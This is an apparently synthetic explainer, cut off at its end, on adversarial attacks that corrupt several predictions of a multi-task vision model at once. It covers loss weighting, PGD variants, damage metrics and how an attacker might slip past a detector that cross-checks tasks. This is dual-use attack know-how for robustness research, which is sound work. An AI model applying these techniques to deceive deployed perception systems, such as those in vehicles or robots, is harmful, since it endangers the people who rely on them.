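# Attacking several tasks at once with one adversarial perturbation: how the objective is formed and balanced

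## What a joint attack is and how its damage is scored

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input that makes the model's output wrong. In images, the change is often too faint for a person to see. A multi-task model makes several predictions from one input. Given a photograph of a room, it can label the objects, estimate how far away each surface is and work out which way each surface faces. Driving and robotics researchers use such models largely because one shared network costs less to train and run than several separate ones.

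In a joint attack, the attacker tries to spoil all of these predictions with one perturbation of the image, which is limited in size. The attacker must therefore decide how much weight to give each task when choosing how to change the pixels, a decision that doesn't arise in an attack on a single prediction.

### Budgets, and the attacks that spend them

Write x for the clean image, y for the correct answer and δ for the perturbation, so that the model receives x + δ. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ:

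‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where p names the norm, i.e. the way of measuring size. Two norms cover nearly all the work on multi-task models. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so on pixel values that run from 0 to 1 a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, and it lets some pixels move a long way if the others stay nearly still. On an image with 300,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, an L2 budget of 5 spread evenly would move each value by about 2.3/255. The result must also remain a valid image. Attackers see to that by clipping, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes: any value that strays outside the permitted range (0 to 255 for an 8-bit picture) goes back to the nearest end of it.

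Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tied the L∞ budget to the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier has no reason to react to changes smaller than that. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the L∞ budget could raise it more, because each pixel contributes separately and has moved as far as the budget allows. The total rise would be εmn, where n is the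 number of pixel values and m is the average size of the slopes. This total grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves more than ε, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a shallow classifier got 99.9% of the perturbed images wrong. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the L2 version of the step, which divides the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking signs.

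Real losses are curved, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test, with the update

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget. (Despite the "descent" in its name the attack climbs the loss.) Under the L∞ norm the projection is just clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. A typical setting comes from Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, who ran 25 steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. A pixel that kept moving the same way would reach its limit after four steps; the remaining steps are there because the gradient changes as the image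 does, and some pixels turn back.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, were less satisfied. They showed that PGD's strength depends heavily on the step size, and that a badly chosen one makes a weak model look robust. Their Auto-PGD adjusts the step as it goes. Writing f for the quantity to maximise and η for the current step size, each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes in some of the previous movement:

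z = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · ∇f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) )

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 · (z − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 · (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) )

with the sign of the gradient in place of the gradient under L∞. The first step size is 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. At fixed checkpoints (iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100) the algorithm halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised f. It also halves η if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best value of f has not improved since. After each halving the search restarts from the best image so far.

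With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six hand-set PGD variants on 32 of 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. The average gain was small, with the models keeping 54.00% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the strongest fixed variant, so the main benefit is not having to guess the step size.

A joint attack depends on its objective function f, which Auto-PGD uses to compute the gradient, decide whether a step succeeded and choose the image it goes back to. For a single task, f is that task's loss, but an attacker targeting three tasks has to construct it.

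### Models with one backbone and several heads

The usual multi-task model has a shared encoder, or backbone, which turns the image into internal features, and one decoder, or head, for each task. In the notation of Ghamizi and colleagues the loss of task i is

Lᵢ(x, yᵢ) = ℓᵢ( Dᵢ(E(x)), yᵢ )

where E is the backbone, Dᵢ the head and ℓᵢ the loss function suited to that task. To get the gradient that an attacker needs, one works backwards from the loss through Dᵢ and then through E to the pixels. The last stretch is common to all tasks, so a perturbation that disturbs the features reaches every head, though it need not hurt them equally.

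Multi-task models vary in how much of the network their tasks share. In *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked models ranging from an all-shared one, in which every task uses the same backbone and only the heads differ, to sets of fully independent networks. For three tasks, the all-shared model had 21.28 million parameters and the independent set had 63.83 million.

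Those three tasks belong to NYUv2, a dataset of 1,449 images from 464 indoor scenes, according to *AutoTaskFormer* (2023). All three are dense tasks, meaning that the model owes an answer for every pixel:

- Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel to a class such as wall or chair, usually from 13 classes. The loss is cross-entropy, which grows as the model puts less probability on the correct class. The metric is mean intersection over union (mIoU): for each class, the pixels that both the prediction and the truth assign to it, divided by the pixels that either does, averaged over classes. Higher is better.
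- Depth estimation gives each pixel a distance, which *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention* (2018) checks against readings from a Microsoft Kinect depth camera. The loss is the L1 loss, i.e. the average absolute difference, and the main metric is absolute error.
- Surface normal prediction gives each pixel the direction in which the surface there points. The loss compares predicted and true directions through the cosine of the angle between them, and the metric is the mean angle in degrees. Lower is better, as with depth.

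*Learning Multiple Dense Prediction Tasks from Partially Annotated Data* (2021) uses the same losses and metrics, which are close to a convention, though the number of metrics per task varies between papers. Guo, Li and colleagues, whose figures are given below, score each task by one metric. Zhang and colleagues use two for segmentation and five each for normals and depth, including the percentage of pixels whose error is below a threshold.

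Two other common datasets are Cityscapes and Taskonomy. Cityscapes holds about 5,000 street-view images. Many papers train two tasks on it, segmentation and depth, and *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) still does this. *Auto-Lambda* (2022) adds a third task, the segmentation of objects into parts, and estimates disparity (inverse depth) instead of depth. Taskonomy covers indoor scenes and has many more tasks. Ghamizi and colleagues used 11 of them, including edges, keypoints and reshading, while Zhang and colleagues used a five-task version called Tiny-Taskonomy. Ghamizi and colleagues deliberately avoided Cityscapes, arguing that its images vary too little and that models trained on it are weak even against single-task attacks, so a successful joint attack there would be weaker evidence.

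### Several objectives, one perturbation

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and wants. Zhang and colleagues use the most common one, the untargeted white-box attack. White-box means that the attacker has the architecture, the trained parameters and the loss functions, and so can compute exact gradients. Untargeted means that the attacker wants to cause errors but doesn't need a specific one, such as a depth map that shows a wall in a particular place. The formulas also assume that the attacker has the correct answers y, which come with a benchmark but not with a stranger's photograph. These assumptions favor the attacker, so they are suited to measuring how fragile a model is and less suited to estimating what an outsider could do.

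Under these terms the joint problem, for k tasks, is to choose one δ that makes every entry in this list large:

L₁(x + δ, y₁), L₂(x + δ, y₂), …, Lₖ(x + δ, yₖ)  subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, with x + δ a valid image

A list of numbers does not usually have a maximum. One perturbation may triple the depth error and barely touch the segmentation, another may wreck the segmentation and leave depth nearly intact, and nothing in the problem as written ranks one above the other. PGD needs a single number to climb, so nearly every method multiplies each loss by a task weight wᵢ and adds the results:

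maximise  w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

Equal weights are the obvious choice, and they often damage some tasks and spare the rest.

An attacker may want only some tasks to fail. Mao and colleagues point out in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that misreading a traffic light's colour can cause an accident even if everything else is right, and that a perturbation devoted to one task harms that task more than a shared one does. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) makes preserving the other tasks part of the goal, since a system that otherwise works normally is less likely to arouse suspicion.

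The case for a joint attack depends on how the system uses its outputs. Ghamizi and colleagues mention systems whose final decision combines several predictions, and attackers who cannot single out one task. Attackers also have a reason to target several tasks when a defender cross-checks them. The detector in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of two tasks and raises an alarm when they disagree. A single-task attack sharply reduced its target's accuracy but left the other task relatively unaffected, which exposed the attack. A joint attack degraded both tasks but could still be detected, since two tasks can fail in visibly different ways. An attacker who leaves one task intact, however, is unlikely to evade such a check.

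### From success rates to relative damage

A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so an attack's success rate is the share of images on which it flips the label. Dense predictions have no such dividing line, because a segmentation map already has some wrong pixels before the attack adds more, and a depth map always has some error. A success rate would therefore need a threshold, such as an mIoU below 20 or a doubled depth error, and Ghamizi and colleagues object that someone would have to pick it by hand. With several tasks, each would need its own threshold, and there would also have to be a rule for images on which only some tasks fail.

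Researchers therefore measure how much worse each task becomes relative to some reference value, and they differ over the reference. Ghamizi and colleagues define the relative task vulnerability of task i as

vᵢ = average over images of [ fᵢ(x + δ, yᵢ) − fᵢ(x, yᵢ) ] / fᵢ(x, yᵢ)

where fᵢ is always an error. For segmentation they therefore use 1 − IoU in place of IoU. A value of 1 means that the error doubled. The measure has no common ceiling. In their strongest attacks segmentation stayed between 0.88 and 0.94 whatever else the model had learned, while the value for one edge task reached 377.8. Segmentation error cannot exceed 1, so a model that starts with an error of 0.5 can never score above 1 on this measure, and the steady 0.9 may mean only that the attack had nothing left to destroy. An error that starts near zero can multiply hundreds of times over.

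Zhang and colleagues average over tasks to get one figure per attack, the average relative performance (ARP):

ARP = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) Σⱼ (±1) · (m′ᵢⱼ − mᵢⱼ) / mᵢⱼ × 100%

N is the number of tasks, Mᵢ the number of metrics for task i, and m and m′ are a metric's values before and after the attack. The sign is plus for errors and minus for metrics where higher is better, so damage always counts as positive. The denominator is again the clean value, m, so a metric such as mIoU can lose at most 100%, while an error can grow by any amount.

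Guo, Li and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-task Adversarial Attacks Using Min-max Optimization*, change the denominator for errors. If b is the value before the attack and a the value after it, the damage is

(b − a) / b when higher is better, and (a − b) / a when lower is better

so that a rising error is divided by the attacked value. No score can now exceed 100%. Halving the mIoU and doubling the depth error both count as 50%, and an error ten times as large counts as 90%. (The case condition printed in the paper contradicts the wording beside it; the published scores follow the wording.) Besides the average, Guo and colleagues report the damage to whichever task the attack harmed least. They call it worst-case performance, worst from the attacker's side; "worst-task damage" is a clearer name.

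Both averages come from research on training. *AutoMTL* (2021) uses relative performance to compare a multi-task model with a baseline, and *Attentive Single-Tasking of Multiple Tasks* (2019) reports the average drop when one network takes on four tasks, which is 5.50% for one backbone and 6.63% for another. The denominator hardly matters for changes this small, since a 5% increase relative to the old error is 4.8% relative to the new one. Attacks increase errors by 100% or more, so the choice of denominator changes the result.

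### One attack scored two ways

Guo and colleagues attacked a three-task NYUv2 model with PGD, equal task weights and an L2 budget of 5. The clean and attacked values below are theirs, and the two right-hand columns show the damage calculated from those values with each of the two denominators.

| Task and metric | Clean | Attacked | Damage relative to clean value | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
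| Segmentation, mIoU (higher is better) | 46.56 | 18.63 | 60% | 60% |
| Depth, absolute error (lower is better) | 40.57 | 84.43 | 108% | 52% |
| Normals, mean angle (lower is better) | 23.41 | 34.70 | 48% | 33% |
| Average over tasks | | | 72% | 48% |
| Least damaged task (normals) | | | 48% | 33% |

For depth, the two scores are (84.43 − 40.57) / 40.57 = 1.08 and (84.43 − 40.57) / 84.43 = 0.52. The first, which divides by the clean error, ranks depth as the hardest-hit task by a wide margin. The second, which divides by the attacked error and so cannot exceed 1, ranks segmentation first. The task that appears hardest hit therefore depends on the denominator. The formula of Ghamizi and colleagues would give a different figure for segmentation, approximately 52%, because 1 − IoU rises from 53.44% to 81.37%. The largest possible rise is 87%, which would occur if IoU fell to zero. The 52% is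 only approximate because they average over images. Normals rank last under every version of the score.

Now suppose an attacker targets only the unbounded average and ignores two of the tasks. With segmentation and normals unharmed, the depth error would have to rise by 216%, to about 128, for the average to reach the same 72%. That is plausible, since another attack in the same paper raised the depth error to 126.39 on the same model with the same budget. The depth-only attack would average 23% on the bounded score, and its worst-task damage would be zero.

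In published results, an attack on one task can score higher than an attack on all three. On the all-shared NYUv2 model of Zhang and colleagues, PGD aimed at depth alone reached an ARP of 105.74. The paper's own joint attack, the Dynamic Gradient Balancing Attack (DGBA), which rescales each task's gradient to reach all three tasks, reached 88.51. The depth-only attack scored higher than DGBA on nine of the 25 NYUv2 models that the paper tested with PGD. With Auto-PGD, the gap on the all-shared model was wider, at 133.54 against 108.57. Zhang and colleagues report that the depth-only attack's damage to the other two tasks averaged 0.15 of its damage to depth. For the three tasks to average 133.54, the depth metrics must have worsened by roughly 308% and the others by about 46%, so depth alone contributes about 103 of the 133.54 points.

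The task that is most effective to attack for a high ARP depends on the metrics. On Tiny-Taskonomy, Zhang and colleagues score each task by its own loss, and cross-entropy, unlike mIoU, has no upper limit. Segmentation is the most effective target there. On the all-shared model, a PGD attack on segmentation alone reached an ARP of 231.23, compared with 231.08 for an attack on the sum of all five losses and 196.07 for DGBA. A high ARP is therefore good evidence that at least one task was damaged, but per-task figures are needed to tell whether all of them were. Zhang and colleagues also plot these figures for some of their attacks.

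The bounded score removes the incentive to increase one task's error without limit, but it does not make scores fully comparable across tasks. An angle between two directions cannot exceed 180°, so normals that start with an error of 23.41° can never score above 87%, while depth can approach 100%. Whether 33% damage to normals is less serious than 60% damage to segmentation also depends on what the robot does with them. Scores are not directly comparable across papers either. Zhang and colleagues give their budget as 8 with no unit, presumably 8 of 255 levels. Guo and colleagues describe 2/255 as a change of one pixel level, which would make sense if their pixel values run from −1 to 1. The two papers' NYUv2 models also differ before any attack, with a clean mIoU of 46.56 for Guo and colleagues and 25.88 for the all-shared model of Zhang and colleagues, and every relative score depends on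 that starting point.

Average damage and damage to the least damaged task can rank two attacks in opposite orders, even within one paper and on one scale. On Cityscapes, with an L2 budget of 5, Guo and colleagues found that equal weights caused 55.69% damage on average and 42.26% to the least damaged task. Weighting each task by the inverse of its loss lowered the average to 48.51% but raised the minimum to 46.33%. An attacker who wants the most disruption overall would keep the equal weights, but one who has to get past a cross-check between tasks would accept the lower average in exchange for the higher minimum.

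## Adding the task losses, and how that fails

The simplest joint attack adds up the task losses and runs PGD on the total. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each step becomes

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓL₁ + ∇ₓL₂ + … + ∇ₓLₖ ) )

Zhang and colleagues call this the Total attack; a more descriptive name is the summed-loss attack. In its weighted form, the attacker multiplies each gradient by a task weight before adding:

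x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign( w₁∇ₓL₁ + w₂∇ₓL₂ + … + wₖ∇ₓLₖ ) )

Only the ratios between the weights matter. Doubling every weight doubles the summed loss but doesn't change the sign of any gradient entry, so averaging the losses gives exactly the same attack as adding them. In Auto-PGD, a task that dominates the total influences both the direction of each step and which image the attacker ends up with.

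Mao and colleagues used the weighted sum in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. They gave each of M tasks the weight 1/M in their theory, and adjusted the weights in their experiments as is usual for training. Weights chosen for training can work poorly in an attack. When they trained a Cityscapes model on attacked images, they gave the auxiliary task a weight of 0.01 in both the attack and the training loss. Such an attack is close to a single-task attack on the main task unless the auxiliary task's gradient is about a hundred times larger than the main task's.

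In *UniNet*, Gurulingan, Arani and Zonooz (2021) built one network for five scene-understanding tasks: object detection, semantic segmentation, instance segmentation (which separates individual objects), depth, and depth per object. They attacked it to learn how the tasks affect each other, mostly one task at a time but also through the sum of the losses. According to Zhang and colleagues, the sum mainly degraded some of the tasks and left the others comparatively intact. Ghamizi and colleagues also used the sum.

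### What the sum damages on NYUv2

The summed-loss attack works on every task only if no task's gradient is much larger than the rest. Zhang and colleagues call this the "non-dominant magnitude assumption" and found that it does not hold on NYUv2. They ran Auto-PGD on the summed loss and on each task's loss alone, and plotted the damage to segmentation, normals and depth separately. The summed-loss attack caused a similar pattern of damage to the attack on segmentation alone, so they concluded that the segmentation gradient sets the attack's direction.

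Their averages give a rough idea of how little the other two losses contribute. On the all-shared model, the segmentation-only attack reached an ARP of 56.39, and its damage to the other tasks averaged 0.46 of its damage to segmentation. This implies about 88% damage to segmentation and an average of 41% to each of the others. The summed-loss attack reached 67.42. If it hurt segmentation just as much, it hurt normals and depth by about 57% on average. That average cannot be below 51%, because neither segmentation metric can lose more than 100%. On the assumption of equal segmentation damage, adding the two losses increased the damage to each of their tasks by about 16 points on average, far less than the damage the depth-only attack did to depth.

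The depth-only attack had a higher ARP than the summed-loss attack on 24 of the 25 NYUv2 models with PGD, and on all 25 with Auto-PGD. Part of this gap arises because ARP puts no limit on the damage to depth.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for better fixed weights. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, with each set adding up to 1, which gives 36 combinations for three tasks. The best weight for segmentation was 0.1, the lowest value on the grid, for every model with both PGD and Auto-PGD. In 43 of the 50 cases, the best combination was 0.1 for segmentation, 0.1 for normals and 0.8 for depth. On the all-shared model, the search raised the ARP from 58.79 to 75.88 with PGD and from 67.42 to 109.36 with Auto-PGD.

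Some of the 0.8 weight on depth probably reflects the score used in the search, since the search maximised ARP, and ARP favours whatever raises the depth error. The best ratio of 8 to 1 therefore doesn't show that the segmentation gradient is eight times too strong. Even with eight times the weight on depth, PGD stayed far below the 105.74 that it reached on depth alone, which suggests that the other gradients still determined the perturbation at many pixels. The best combination also lies at the corner of the grid, so a wider search might have found a better one. The search already requires 36 attacks instead of one.

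### Four pixels and two tasks

A very small example shows what happens inside a single step. Take an image with four pixels and a model with two tasks, whose gradients are

g₁ = (6, −4, 5, −3) and g₂ = (−0.2, −0.5, 0.3, 0.4)

Under an L∞ budget, each pixel moves up or down by the step size α. To first order, a task's loss changes by α times the sum of its gradient entries, each multiplied by the sign of that pixel's move. The largest such increase is α times the L1 norm of the task's gradient (the sum of its entries' absolute values), which is 18α for task 1 and 1.4α for task 2. The table omits the factor α.

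| Rule | Combined gradient | Step | Task 1 gain (of 18) | Task 2 gain (of 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (5.8, −4.5, 5.3, −2.6) | (+, −, +, −) | 18 | 0.2 |
| Divide each gradient by its L1 norm, then add | (0.19, −0.58, 0.49, 0.12) | (+, −, +, +) | 12 | 1.0 |
| Take the signs, add them, take the sign again | (0, −2, 2, 0) | (0, −, +, 0) | 9 | 0.8 |

The two tasks' gradients have the same sign at pixels 2 and 3 and opposite signs at pixels 1 and 4. When the attacker adds the gradients, the sum takes task 1's sign at pixels 1 and 4, so the step is identical to a single-task attack on task 1. Task 2 gains 0.5 + 0.3 from pixels 2 and 3 and loses 0.2 + 0.4 from pixels 1 and 4. The net gain of 0.2 is 14% of the 1.4 that a single-task attack on task 2 would achieve.

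Dividing by the L1 norm turns each entry into a share of its own task's total. Pixel 4 accounts for 17% of task 1's possible gain and 29% of task 2's, so it now moves in the direction that favours task 2. Pixel 1 accounts for 33% of task 1's and 14% of task 2's, so it still moves in the direction that favours task 1. Task 1 gets 67% of its possible gain and task 2 gets 71%. Giving task 2 pixel 1 instead of pixel 4 would have been worse for both tasks, with a gain of only 6 for task 1 and 0.6 for task 2.

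Taking the sign of each task's gradient before adding gives every task equal weight at each pixel, whatever the size of its gradient. With two tasks, opposite signs cancel, so half of the pixels in the example don't change, and the attack is weaker on both tasks than it was when each gradient was divided by its norm. With three tasks, the signs cannot cancel unless a gradient entry is exactly zero, so each pixel moves in the direction that most tasks favor. This uses the full perturbation budget but ignores how much each pixel matters to each task, so two tasks that a pixel barely affects can override a third that depends on it.

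Zhang and colleagues tested sign-before-sum under the name SignTotal and called it ineffective, which is harsher than their results justify. At ε = 8, it had a higher ARP than the plain sum on all 25 NYUv2 models, with both PGD and Auto-PGD. On the all-shared model, it raised the PGD score from 58.79 to 83.56. It was ineffective only compared with DGBA, which scored higher still. But at ε = 4 with Auto-PGD, the plain sum scored higher than sign-before-sum on four of the 25 models.

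### Four causes of an uneven attack

Adding the losses ignores their units. Cross-entropy and cosine have no unit, but a depth error is a distance. If the loss of task 2 in the example is a depth error in metres, converting it to centimetres multiplies g₂ by 100, so the sum becomes (−14, −54, 35, 37) and the step becomes (−, −, +, +). The step now achieves the largest possible gain on task 2 and 0 of a possible 18 on task 1, although the image and the model haven't changed. Published depth errors differ by a similar factor. The clean NYUv2 error is 0.55 for the all-shared model of Zhang and colleagues and 40.57 for that of Guo and colleagues, most likely because the second figure uses a unit 100 times smaller.

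Mao and colleagues found a related effect on Taskonomy. As they added tasks one by one, the L2 norm of the joint gradient generally shrank, but depth was an exception. They attributed this to depth's output range, which runs from zero to infinity, because larger outputs produce a larger loss and therefore a larger gradient. Any rule that scales a task by its own size, such as dividing by the L1 norm, completely cancels a change of units.

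Two losses can have the same unit, and even the same value, but gradients of different sizes. The loss measures how wrong the model is now, and the gradient measures how quickly changing the pixels would increase that error. If both tasks in the example had a loss of exactly 2.0, dividing each gradient by its loss would leave the gradients' relative sizes unchanged, and task 1 would still determine the perturbation at both disputed pixels.

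Fixed weights can correct this, and they don't have to be exact. If task 1 has weight 1, any weight between 7.5 and 30 on task 2 produces the balanced step in the example. Below 7.5, task 1 determines the step at both disputed pixels, and above 30, task 2 does. Dividing by the L1 norms is equivalent to giving task 2 a weight of 18/1.4, or about 12.9, which is well within this range.

**Losses that rise at different speeds.** The window moves as the attack proceeds. For a pixel to which the model gives the correct class with probability p, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p. It is 0.01 while the model is 99% sure and 0.99 once the model is 99% sure of something else, so the pull of that pixel grows about a hundredfold as the attack succeeds. An L1 depth loss has the same slope however large the error becomes. A loss built on the cosine of an angle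 has a slope proportional to the sine, so it pulls hardest when the predicted direction is 90° off and not at all when it is 180° off, where the loss has reached its ceiling. (These are slopes at the model's output. The slope at the pixels also depends on the network in between.)

So weights that balance the tasks at step one may no longer do so at step twenty. If the attacker in the example fixes task 2's weight at 12.9 and task 2's gradient then triples while task 1's stays the same, the effective weight rises to about 39. That is above the upper limit of 30, so the attack gains nothing on task 1. If task 1's gradient doubles instead, the effective weight falls to about 6.4 and task 2 is back at 0.2 of 1.4.

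Another problem is that cross-entropy can rise much further after a pixel is misclassified, as the model grows more confident in the wrong label. This extra confidence doesn't lower mIoU, which depends only on the predicted labels. A summed-loss attack can therefore keep using its perturbation budget on pixels that are already misclassified.

The two tasks conflict on pixels 1 and 4, where the weights decide only which task loses, so no choice of weights gives the tasks 18 and 1.4 at once. The usual test for conflict is whether the dot product of the gradients is negative. Here it is +1.1, which counts as mild agreement even though the tasks disagree on half of the pixels. An L∞ budget caps the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker has to settle each disagreement separately. Some methods therefore change how they choose the step when gradients disagree, instead of looking for better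 weights.

Real tasks can plausibly conflict. The tasks in *UniNet* draw on different semantic and geometric information, and the paper predicts that they will either complement or conflict with each other. Mao and colleagues argue that task gradients partly cancel as an attacker adds more targets, and they base a theorem about multi-task robustness on this cancellation.

An uneven attack is therefore hard to interpret. When Mao and colleagues attacked several Taskonomy tasks together, some tasks held up better than others, and they suggested that some are inherently harder to attack. That may be true, but the results would look the same if those tasks had little influence on the summed loss. One would have to attack the resistant tasks alone, or reweight them, before concluding that they are harder to attack.

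### Imbalance inside a single loss

The same problem can occur when there is only one task, because the loss for that task may itself be a sum. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, studied it in image classifiers. A classifier gives each class a score, and attackers often maximise the margin loss

z_max − z_y

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z_max is the highest score among the wrong ones. The attack succeeds when the margin becomes positive. The attacker can work towards that by raising z_max or by lowering z_y, and the gradient of the loss is the sum of the gradients for the two.

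Ma and colleagues illustrate the danger with an input that starts at 0 and can move as far as −2 or +2. Lowering the correct score pulls it strongly towards +2, while raising the wrong score pulls it weakly towards −2. The attack follows the stronger pull to +2, where the classifier is still right, although the classifier would have been wrong at −2. An evaluator who sees only the failed attack would report the model as robust on this input.

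To measure the imbalance, they look only at the pixels where the two gradients have opposite signs. Let r₁ be the total size of the combined gradient over the pixels where the z_max term is larger, and r₂ the same total over the pixels where the −z_y term is larger. The gradient imbalance ratio is then

max( r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁ )

so a value of 1 means balance. Applied to the two tasks in the four-pixel example, the ratio is infinite for the plain sum, because task 1 wins every disputed pixel. After division by the L1 norms it is 1.6.

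Their remedy, the Margin Decomposition attack, splits 100 steps into two stages. For the first 20 steps it attacks one of the two terms, switching terms at each restart, and for the remaining 80 it attacks the full margin. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks towards zero. They tested the attack on 17 defences, all trained on attacked images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with an L∞ budget of 8/255. For six of the 17, it brought accuracy more than two percentage points below the lowest figure from four existing single attacks.

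Compared with PGD alone, the differences were much larger:

| Defence | Accuracy under PGD | Best of the four earlier attacks | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 73.05% | 50.85% | 45.07% |
| FeaScatter | 69.35% | 44.89% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 44.73% | 39.39% |
| Sense | 60.61% | 46.32% | 39.91% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 45.32% | 44.70% |

Under PGD, Adv-Interp and FeaScatter appeared to be the two most robust of all 17 defences, but under Margin Decomposition they ranked tenth and fourteenth. The measured robustness of standard adversarial training hardly changed, whereas a generally stronger attack would have lowered it too. On all four overestimated defences in the table, attacking the z_max term alone worked better than attacking the full margin, which adds a second term.

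More steps and restarts with the same objective did not help much. Ma and colleagues ran PGD with 400 steps and 100 restarts on 1,000 images, and Adv-Interp still kept 70.70% accuracy. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, slightly raised the apparent robustness of three of the four defences.

A training experiment points to label smoothing as one cause. Label smoothing trains a classifier to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes, which tends to flatten those classes' gradients and so weakens the z_max term. Ma and colleagues trained the same network with and without it. With ordinary training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0 to 10.86%, but accuracy under Margin Decomposition was 0 for both versions. With adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but this gain was an artefact of the attack, since accuracy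 under Margin Decomposition went from 44.70% to 44.54%.

However, the gap nearly vanishes when evaluators use a set of attacks and keep the best result for each image. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble, brought Adv-Interp down to 36.46%, and an ensemble that included Margin Decomposition brought it down to 36.55%. Across all 17 defences, the two ensembles never differed by more than 0.40 points. These results also show that Margin Decomposition on its own still overestimated Adv-Interp's robustness by more than eight points. The imbalance ratio doesn't work as a measure of robustness either, since one defence with a higher ratio than Sense was more than 11 points more robust.

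The study does support the point that weights become outdated. On five images attacked through Adv-Interp, the ratio dropped within the first few steps whichever loss the attacker used, so a ratio measured on the clean image would soon have been inaccurate. Only the attack on the weaker term brought the ratio steadily towards 1.

The comparison with joint attacks is limited, however. An attacker can drop one half of a margin if the other works better, because both lead to the same error. In a joint attack, every loss is a goal in itself, so dropping the dominant task's loss would just mean that task is neglected instead.

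### When the plain sum is enough

The imbalance has much less effect when the perturbation budget ε is large. Zhang and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 16 and found a few settings in which the summed-loss attack and DGBA performed almost identically from ε = 10 upwards. They attribute this to stronger noise making every attack more effective. On one Tiny-Taskonomy model, the summed-loss attack under PGD scored 13% below DGBA at ε = 4 but only 6% below at ε = 8. However, stronger noise is also easier to see, so the summed-loss attack catches up at budgets that are less useful to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

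Summing the task losses generally worked well on Tiny-Taskonomy. With PGD at ε = 8, the sum came within about 6% of DGBA on 13 of the 15 models and beat it on the other two, the all-shared model and the set of independent networks. The all-shared result doesn't show that the sum balanced the tasks, though, because an attack on segmentation alone scored practically the same on that model. A sum dominated by segmentation would therefore look just as strong.

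Two task gradients can reinforce each other as well as compete, so adding a second loss can even help with the first. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020) tested universal perturbations, where one δ has to work on many images, and compared an attack on depth alone with one that weighted depth and segmentation at 0.5 each. The equal-weight attack did significantly better with both the fast gradient sign method and its momentum variant. The paper's explanation, a guess, is that segmentation adds high-level information to the low-level signal from depth.

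The sum is easiest to defend when all the losses are of one kind. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-task attack as maximising a weighted sum of losses, where every task is classification. If all of those tasks use cross-entropy, the losses share the same units and follow the same curve as their tasks fail. The paper studies how to attack one task that the attacker can't see, so it doesn't test how evenly the sum spreads damage across tasks. The damage could still be uneven. When a head is 99% sure of the right answer, the slope of its loss with respect to that answer's logit has a size of 0.01. When a head is 60% sure, the size is 0.4, forty times as large. Early steps would then mostly attack the less certain task, and the slope of its loss would grow as it failed.

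## Dividing each task's gradient by its loss

Fixed task weights become outdated during an attack, because the losses and their gradients keep changing. The Dynamic Gradient Balancing Attack (DGBA) sets new weights at every step. Each task's weight is the inverse of its loss, which gives the update

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓL₁/L₁ + ∇ₓL₂/L₂ + … + ∇ₓLₖ/Lₖ ) )

*Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method under the name GB-MTA. A peer-reviewed version with the same main results on undefended models appeared in *Neurocomputing* in December 2025.

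### From relative damage to a one-line rule

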